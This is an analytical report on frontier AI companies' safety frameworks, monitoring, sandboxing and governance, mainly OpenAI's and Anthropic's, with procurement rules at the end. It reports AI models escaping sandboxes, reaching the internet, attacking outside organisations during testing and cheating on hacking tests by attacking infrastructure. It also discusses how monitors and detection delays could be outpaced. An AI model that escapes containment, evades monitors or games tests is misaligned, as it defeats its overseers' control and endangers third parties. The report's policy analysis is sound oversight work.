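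The requirements also differ by category. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only security controls, while one that reaches High in cybersecurity needs protection against misuse before release and protection against its own misalignment (acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". In its table, OpenAI describes the misalignment danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to act for long periods without direction, but the requirement beside it doesn't include that condition. This wording seems to have led to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its framework ambiguous.

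### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

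The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees them. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". But the framework doesn't require the board's approval before a launch. If the advisory group found a model's safeguards too weak, the chief executive could still release it without violating the framework, unless the board reversed the decision.

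OpenAI will have third parties test its safeguards if it considers this warranted and if good testers are available. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, and can report suspected violations internally.

### Eight claims about safety

An appendix lists claims that OpenAI could make to show that it has dealt with a risk, and gives examples of safeguards that would support them. Three of the claims concern people who misuse a model, and five concern a model that causes harm by itself.

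| Danger | Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Robustness | Users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, for instance because it refuses and resists jailbreaks | Mostly behavioural |
| Misuse | Usage monitoring | Monitors stop or catch misuse before it does too much harm | Monitoring, with technical enforcement where the system blocks requests or answers |
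| Misuse | Trust-based access | The people who get access won't use it for severe harm | Technical enforcement of who gets in, then reliance on their conduct |
| Misalignment | Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | None; this is a test result |
| Misalignment | Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations | Behavioural |
| Misalignment | Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions that rule out the harm | Behavioural |
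| Misalignment | System oversight | People and other AI systems detect and prevent harmful actions | Monitoring, with technical enforcement where an action needs approval |
| Misalignment | System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to do the harm | Technical enforcement |

A few examples don't fit neatly. Under robustness, OpenAI includes removing dangerous knowledge from the model, which changes what the model knows as well as how it behaves. Under system oversight, it includes both requiring human approval before an action and reviewing logs afterwards, though only the approval requirement can stop the action.

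OpenAI has to address "all plausible known vectors" (routes to severe harm), but it can address each one with "one or more" of the claims. For misuse, sufficiently robust refusals by the model could therefore be enough without a filter. For misalignment, OpenAI could rely on evidence that a model behaves well instead of limiting what the model can access.

Suppose a model with High cybersecurity capability runs thousands of coding sessions inside OpenAI and could cause harm by getting onto the internet and attacking somebody. OpenAI could remove the internet connection and have testers try to restore it. Or it could give the model chances to use an open connection in 3,000 tests and find that it never does. Zero failures in those tests would still be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 1,000, or about 100 attempts to get online over 100,000 sessions. That calculation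 also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

The framework makes such a substitution harder in some cases. If OpenAI finds that a model is able and inclined to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards work despite this, and an argument that relies on the model's good character would surely be weaker. The advisory group can also reject weak evidence. OpenAI describes all the safeguards in the appendix as examples, so the group could ask for more than one claim, but it could also accept something that isn't on the list.

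Security controls are different because OpenAI "will require" them for every High model. They include multi-factor authentication, encryption, separate network segments, and access limited to people who need it for their jobs. Most of these protect the model weights from theft, but isolating workloads can also limit what a model can reach. The EU's Code of Practice is similar, with unranked examples of safeguards for a model's behaviour but specific measures for securing its weights.

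### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

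The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, OpenAI's models will stop few determined people by refusing to explain it. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because a rival's badly contained agent doesn't make OpenAI's agents safer to run.

The "more protective" standard is also easy to meet when the rival has almost no safeguards. If the rival's model has none, modest refusal training is enough. If other companies adopted the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

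A less noticeable provision could have a similar effect. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. Unlike an adjustment under the clause, this routine judgement doesn't require a public announcement. A rival's release could therefore make the group more willing to accept a weak safeguard without OpenAI saying that it had adjusted its requirements.

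### Whether the framework guarantees anything

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct criticism of the framework. It uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy or hard for people to do. On the paper's scale, a text can allow, encourage, request, demand, discourage or refuse an action. People can work around everything except a demand or a refusal. For example, a notice telling visitors to sign in is a request, while a turnstile that stays locked until they do is a demand. The scale is similar to enforcement strength, but applied to a company's leaders instead of its models.

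Coggins and colleagues coded passages from the framework by what each allows or asks the leadership, the advisory group and the board committee to do. They coded the sentence that lets leadership "approve or reject" recommendations as allowing the chief executive to overrule the advisory group, and the committee's oversight as a request for accountability. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk from the academic literature, and found that it requests evaluation of some risks in three of them and demands evaluation of none. They conclude that the framework does not guarantee any mitigation and lets the chief executive deploy dangerous systems, especially when rivals do so.

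Some of the coding is harsh. The paper finds that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to deploy systems with Medium capability for severe harm, citing a line in the change log where OpenAI drops the terms "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical part in its decisions. "Allows" would be a better word. The paper also states that the chief executive co-leads the board committee, but Sam Altman had left it in September 2024.

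A larger problem is that hardly any policy could pass the paper's test. One of its reasons for finding no demands is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The text of a criminal statute is a file too, and people obey it because courts and police enforce it. By this standard a strict framework and a lax one would both fail to demand anything, so readers learn little about OpenAI from the label alone. The point about the chief executive is stronger, because OpenAI could have required the board's consent before anyone overruled the advisory group.

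A company can also follow a voluntary framework. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until 28 August. A company that didn't take its framework seriously would probably have avoided such an expensive delay. But OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after the breach of Hugging Face in July, so the framework may not have been the only reason for the delay.

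The same episode shows how much discretion the framework's wording gives OpenAI. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt at the Critical level, but it paused only some training and continued smaller-scale work. It can argue that the halt didn't yet apply, because it didn't class Astra as Critical until 1 September, and by then it had worked out what safeguards the model needed. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it would "expect to further update" the text before any model reached Critical. Astra reached that level under the old text, whose appendix gives examples only for High. OpenAI broke no rule, because it had stated only an expectation. Coggins and colleagues were looking for this kind of gap.

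OpenAI presents leadership's final say as a normal part of the process. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it describes the two thresholds as tied to "specific operational commitments", promises to reassess safeguards when new evidence appears, and calls the framework "a living document". More recently, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has also argued that governments "should enact safety and security requirements".

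### A second framework for the law

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It serves as the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. When announcing it, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

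The new document covers a wider range of dangers, including manipulation and loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers of risk. For cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, the top two tiers largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical. But the tiers lack the older framework's lists of required safeguards. In the section on mitigation, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that bring risks down to "acceptable levels". The only tools named there are for monitoring, such as classifiers and human review, which show whether the company needs to do more. The company could satisfy that section with refusal training if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The full version that goes to the EU's AI Office may be more specific.

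The document is much more concrete on security. OpenAI states that it encrypts model weights, requires several people to approve access, and runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing connections. Less than two months later, OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, in which, it says, its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them. The statement about sandboxes may still have been true, because it doesn't specify how hard the sandbox must be to escape.

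SB 53 requires a company to follow its official framework, but it is no longer clear that the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's thresholds and its rule about halting development, is that framework. California's attorney general could argue that it still counts, since OpenAI writes that it and the newer document "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. OpenAI could reply that it named the newer document as its framework under the law. New York requires a detailed description, which the word "appropriate" may not satisfy.

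### Monitoring at a fifth of the cost

In August OpenAI announced changes that went well beyond either document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI itself wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

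OpenAI had already made some changes. It required stronger sandboxes wherever a model's code runs, and designed its network so that a breach of one part would not by itself open a route to the internet. It also made a new monitoring system mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, the requirement covered all tool use. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

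Small detectors first check the model's internal activity as it produces each word or word fragment. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If running the models in a training job takes 10,000 chips, monitoring them takes the equivalent of about 2,000 more.

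OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. An agent could therefore keep going for an hour even if everyone followed the procedure, and breaking into a server can take much less time than that. In September, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported on an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox.

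By November OpenAI had built a faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects all the research computing on which models run and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if Control Room itself fails, which is the safer way to fail. Because the 35 seconds start at the decision, the system does nothing about slow detection. Automating the decision would help more. Under the measures OpenAI published on 18 November, training takes place offline and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training offline limits the model from the start, and monitoring triggers a block if the model gets past that limit.

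### Safeguards for the first Critical model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains why the company thought its first Critical model was safe enough to release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to jailbreak it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but about 85 in every 1,000 such attempts would still get past Astra's refusals, so refusals alone would be a poor basis for claiming robustness. OpenAI also added classifiers outside the model, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

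OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. Researchers set very hard hacking exercises that a model could cheat on by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In ordinary use, a second set of classifiers checks Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stops anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI therefore used both a behavioural safeguard and technical enforcement against misalignment, although the framework would have let it base its case on just one.

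OpenAI ranks alignment above safeguards that detect and contain misaligned actions. It calls these safeguards "a second layer of defense", writes that they "cannot replace good alignment", and hopes that future models will never trigger them. Factory safety uses the opposite order, ranking machine guards above the training of workers. OpenAI has a reason to differ, because a model, unlike a metal press, may look for a way past its safeguards. In expert tests, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox using previously unknown flaws, so containment that works on one model may not work on the next. But the evidence for good behaviour comes from tests, and a more capable model may also be better at recognising them. Removing a connection altogether avoids both problems, but the model then can't do any work that requires one.

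OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk under the existing framework. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### Practices without a rulebook

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered "initial guidelines" and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November post, describes how OpenAI uses alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring from training to release. Version 2 still seems to be the framework in force.

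The monitoring that OpenAI calls "required" is a rule the company set for its own staff, and it can change that rule as easily as it made it. If a competitor pulled ahead and OpenAI wanted the 20% back, it could turn off the monitoring for some training runs without contradicting its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits OpenAI to "appropriate" measures and mentions neither the 30-minute alert nor the offline training. If this did not materially change the framework, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to announce it.

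The posts have some legal weight. OpenAI would risk violating California's ban on false statements if it described monitoring that it didn't carry out. The ban requires OpenAI to describe its safeguards honestly, so the company could weaken them and still comply by updating the description. For a model on sale in the EU, OpenAI must also describe its safety measures to the AI Office, which could ask why one had disappeared.

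## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and other developers' frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its own. Anthropic has issued eight new versions since. The first version listed the safeguards that dangerous models would need, and the second stated what the safeguards had to achieve. In the current version, Anthropic mostly promises to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, though it still makes one fairly exact promise about filters.

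### The ASL-3 standards

Early versions of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In October 2024, version 2 made the requirements for the third level "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

ASL-3 consisted of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. Under the Deployment Standard, safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and any system open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead. The Security Standard required defences against theft of the model weights and specified which attackers they had to keep out.

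Neither standard set a pass mark, but Anthropic backed both with a strong pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". If refusal training had failed the red-teaming, Anthropic would have had to add another safeguard or hold the model back.

Alongside version 2, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for meeting the Deployment Standard, and Anthropic's record of policy updates (2026) reproduces the plan. It had four layers: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of finished answers, and rapid response to newly found jailbreaks. Refusal training was not one of the layers. The plan included changing the model's prompt only as a stopgap for when staff could not fix a jailbreak at once.

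A company can weaken a rule of this kind without changing the safeguards by shortening the list of attackers they must stop. Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3 in May 2025. That month, version 2.2 of its policy removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers covered by the Security Standard, so the company no longer had to show that it could stop its own most skilled staff. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal the weights and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users sharing a jailbreak, which is a plausible account of the risk from biological weapons.

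Exact commitments also caused a smaller problem. After a year under version 1, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2 extended the deadline to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That may well be true, but outsiders could see the lapse only because version 1 set a specific deadline.

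### What version 3 promises

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, it says, the others would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

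Anthropic also stopped specifying controls for future models because it found a fixed list "overly rigid". It says a developer should instead make a strong argument that its models are safe. For a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects that argument to include restrictions on the model's behaviour, quick detection of misuse, or both. The developer can choose the kind of safeguard but should give evidence of its enforcement strength by showing that jailbreaks can't reliably get around it.

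Anthropic's plan for its own models is more specific. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". These classifiers are filters trained on a written set of rules about which content to block. The details can change, but the replacements must be "equally or more robust". This works like an equivalence clause based on enforcement strength, so Anthropic could replace the filters with refusal training only if the training held up as well under attack. An outsider would need the original filters' test results to check that.

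A footnote makes it harder to tell exactly what the company has promised, because it describes the company's plan as a summary of commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. Those documents include the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, and the Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months.

| Safeguard | Status | What Anthropic has promised | Could refusal training alone satisfy it? |
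|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against help with chemical and biological weapons | Commitment | To keep them, or something at least as robust | Only if it were as robust as the filters |
| Safeguards against a misaligned model | Description | To report on the model's behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Yes |
| Logs of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for problems | Goal | To achieve it and grade its own progress | No |
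| Sandboxes and other blocks on models used inside the company | Description | To keep to what the Risk Report describes, or report noteworthy changes | Not while the description stands |

The goals are "not hard commitments". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic says missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. Anthropic also promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

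These descriptions bind Anthropic slightly more than ordinary publicity would. After describing a safeguard in a Risk Report, Anthropic must either follow the description or report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Anthropic could therefore remove a sandbox in January, tell the public in June, and still comply with the policy if it had good reason to think the risk was no higher.

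The redlines, which mark edits between versions, show few changes to safeguards since February. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for automated research in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and narrowed the one for novel biological weapons in version 3.3. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

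### Critics of the change and Anthropic's defence

Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, accused Anthropic in October 2026 of abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the accusation and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework to satisfy regulators, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. As with OpenAI's two documents, the one that a state can enforce may be the less well-known one.

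Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strong filters against biological weapons and the delayed release of its Mythos model.

Calvin's description of the text is accurate, except that Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models. The second is when every competitor at that level can show that its risks are contained, in which case Anthropic must match their safeguards. Both commitments apply only to models that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the more likely situation, where some competitors are careful and some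 are not, the policy requires no delay.

The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could rewrite it and eventually did. The company has also held models back when no rule required it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes other voluntary steps, such as giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and hopes "to formalize" them over time. Until then, Anthropic can end them without breaking its policy.

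The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) holds a middle position in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's latest Risk Report. He writes that he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects Anthropic to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. He thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but he would like them to honour thresholds even when that seems unnecessary, because the original idea was to agree on the response in advance.

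### A goal that outsiders could check

The Roadmap's best example of a checkable promise concerned Anthropic's own ability to find jailbreaks. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past its filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would match or beat all the bounty participants together at getting past its filters on chemical and biological weapons. It said it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

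Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October. Staff built an automated system and compared its findings with those from bounties run on the biological weapons filters from 20 April to 11 September. The promise included a deadline and a comparison whose result Anthropic couldn't fully control, since it didn't know in February what hundreds of outsiders would find.

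The goal still left Anthropic a good deal of discretion, because the company itself judged whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". If the outsiders found three serious jailbreaks and the automated system found 40 minor ones, Anthropic would have to decide which set was more substantial. The goal also measured how well Anthropic searches for weaknesses rather than how many remain. A developer could have an excellent search method and still have a filter with many weaknesses, although it would at least know about them.

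Other goals were easier to meet. By April, Anthropic had launched ambitious security research projects, a goal it then replaced with more detailed ones, and had completed an internal report on data retention. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October Roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development. Anyone will be able to check whether the framework appears on time, but publishing it won't by itself make any model safer.

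### Monitoring and blocking in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. It separates "asynchronous monitoring", which examines what models have already done, from "blocking interventions". The blocking interventions are security for the model weights, sandboxes in training and testing, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes and blocking classifiers for models used inside the company. Most of the laws and pledges do not make this distinction between monitoring and technical enforcement.

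The safeguards form one part of a longer argument about misaligned models. Anthropic divides the risk according to whether it knows about the misalignment and, if it doesn't, whether the misalignment is pervasive (appearing across many situations) or confined to particular contexts. For each type, it breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

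Evidence about the model's behaviour lowers the first two factors, while monitoring and blocking lower the third. Because the factors multiply, good behaviour can make up for weak safeguards. A 1-in-1,000 chance of misalignment with safeguards that miss 10% of the harm gives the same result as a 1-in-10,000 chance with no safeguards.

Anthropic is more confident in its models' behaviour than in its safeguards. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. It calls prevention "likely" for the other types of misalignment.

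That last judgement seems to depend largely on monitoring. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model would have to reason at length about a harmful plan before succeeding even once, so monitors would catch it at some stage. This is reasonable for slow plans that people can reverse. Monitoring is less useful when a model copies its own weights to an outside server, because detecting the copy afterwards doesn't undo it. Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately and expects to catch and contain those too, but Mowshowitz isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping.

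He also disputes the judgement about pervasive misalignment. If a model were misaligned across many situations and nobody knew, monitoring would already have missed the problem, so there would be little reason to expect monitoring to prevent the harm. The first and third factors in the formula are therefore not independent, and the safeguards are probably weakest when Anthropic needs them most. Blocking is less affected, because withholding a network connection works whether or not anyone suspects the model.

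Claude recently attacked three outside organisations during Anthropic's own testing, a failure that bears on how far each kind of safeguard can be relied on. Mowshowitz writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in that evaluation, and that Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old logs. The sandbox had a gap that monitoring should have revealed but didn't. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

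The second failure involved the filters that Anthropic promises to maintain. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A security researcher's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the disclosure led to a retroactive change in the rating for chemical and biological risk as well. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably limited. But a filter gives no protection where it isn't running, however well it tests, and Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months.

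Anthropic disclosed this failure, along with a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but now thinks he was wrong, because they contain a lot of alarming information that the company didn't have to reveal.

### Who reviews the Risk Reports

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to proceed with a model. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This approval requirement is a stronger check than OpenAI's framework provides for an ordinary launch, but it applies only in that case.

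A report needs outside review only if it covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and contains redactions that would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The trust could have asked for a review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". That reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had described its filters on time without having to test any of them.

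The reviews so far have been more demanding. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on automated research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one and had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the section's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. In October, Mowshowitz reported that METR had again questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

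### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, staff develop safeguards, test how robust they are and write the safety case, which an internal governance body must approve before general release. The framework lists safety training, monitoring, user verification and jailbreak detection as possible safeguards but doesn't rank them. Refusal training alone could pass if the governance body found the evidence good enough. The framework is more specific about security, matching each capability level to a recommended level of protection for the model's weights.

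xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 listed three safeguards against misuse side by side: training the model to decline harmful requests, giving it a system prompt that restates the refusal policy, and filtering inputs and outputs. The first two are behavioural, and a system prompt is about the weakest safeguard a developer can add, as the Replit case showed. Yet xAI also set a figure of the kind that Anthropic and Google avoid. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries before release.

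A limit of 5% is lenient for questions about weapons of mass destruction, but an outsider with the same queries could check whether a model meets it. The limit also matters more than the list of safeguards. If a model protected only by a system prompt answered 12% of the queries, xAI would have had to strengthen the safeguards. A company that used three kinds of filter but set no limit could release a model that answered even more of them.

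Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 based its commitments on the outcomes a model could enable. If a model could substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level. If the model could uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop development. The promise to withhold release mattered more than any safeguard around the model when users could download the model and run it without filters.

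### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

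| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including deployment measures | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The overall figure of 54% is the average of the four figures in the last column, so the parts seem to be weighted equally. Risk treatment, which includes deployment measures (the study's term for safeguards against misuse), had the highest median, but 21% is still low. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, and the measures against loss of control were mostly open research questions.

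Under the study's benchmark, a framework should pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection, which is close to requiring a specific enforcement strength. For example, once a model helps novices complete a certain share of the steps towards a weapon, its safeguards must stop a certain share of attacks. The company should then show why that level of protection keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit. Every company scored under 25% on defining such a limit, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

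Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of the low scores reflect a demanding standard, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, which came two months after the study appeared, and a rewrite that OpenAI has announced. Anthropic's new version would probably score higher for its regular reports and outside reviews, but lower for no longer specifying future safeguards.

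A higher score wouldn't necessarily mean stronger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and their examples of deployment measures put fine-tuning, filters and usage monitoring in the same category. A company could earn credit in that category for a detailed promise to train its model to refuse, without promising to block any answers.

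## Government procurement rules and contracts

A government can specify safeguards more exactly when it buys AI than when it regulates it, because a contract can cover one product for one use, while a law has to fit thousands of products, including some that don't exist yet. For example, an agency buying a coding agent could require that the agent never hold credentials for the live database. Before accepting the product, the agency could test it by telling the agent to delete a live record. If the record disappeared, the agency could refuse to pay without having to convince a court that the supplier's safeguards were less than "appropriate".

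A government buyer mainly protects its own interests. It wants its data kept secret and its work done, and it may not want a supplier to limit what it can do. US procurement documents are fairly exact about data but vaguer about how a model should behave. In 2026, two parts of the US government tried to remove suppliers' own restrictions altogether.

### The White House memos for civilian agencies

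The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, sets the rules that civilian agencies follow when they use and buy AI. In April 2025 the White House (2025) announced two OMB memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into procedures for officials.

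M-25-21 applies to agencies rather than suppliers. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* summarises it as requiring agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and ensure that people can intervene. Where practicable, the system must also have an "appropriate" fail-safe, which could be a hard limit on what the system can do or only an off switch. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver.

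M-25-22 directs agencies to put protections into their contracts, such as a ban on suppliers training their public models on non-public government data without consent. The third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, covers how models behave and implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies should buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and they had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

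A supplier would meet those two principles mostly through training and system prompts, since a filter can't easily make an answer truthful. So M-26-04 calls for behavioural safeguards, and its value depends on how well somebody tests them. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency that accepts a supplier's own evaluation gives up one of its main advantages over a legislator.

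### The draft clause on safeguarding AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, went further in March 2026 by drafting a standard clause, 552.239-7001, for its AI contracts. The clause is not yet binding. GSA replaced the first draft on 17 June, and the revision was still a proposal on 20 July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA does not appear to have finalised it since.

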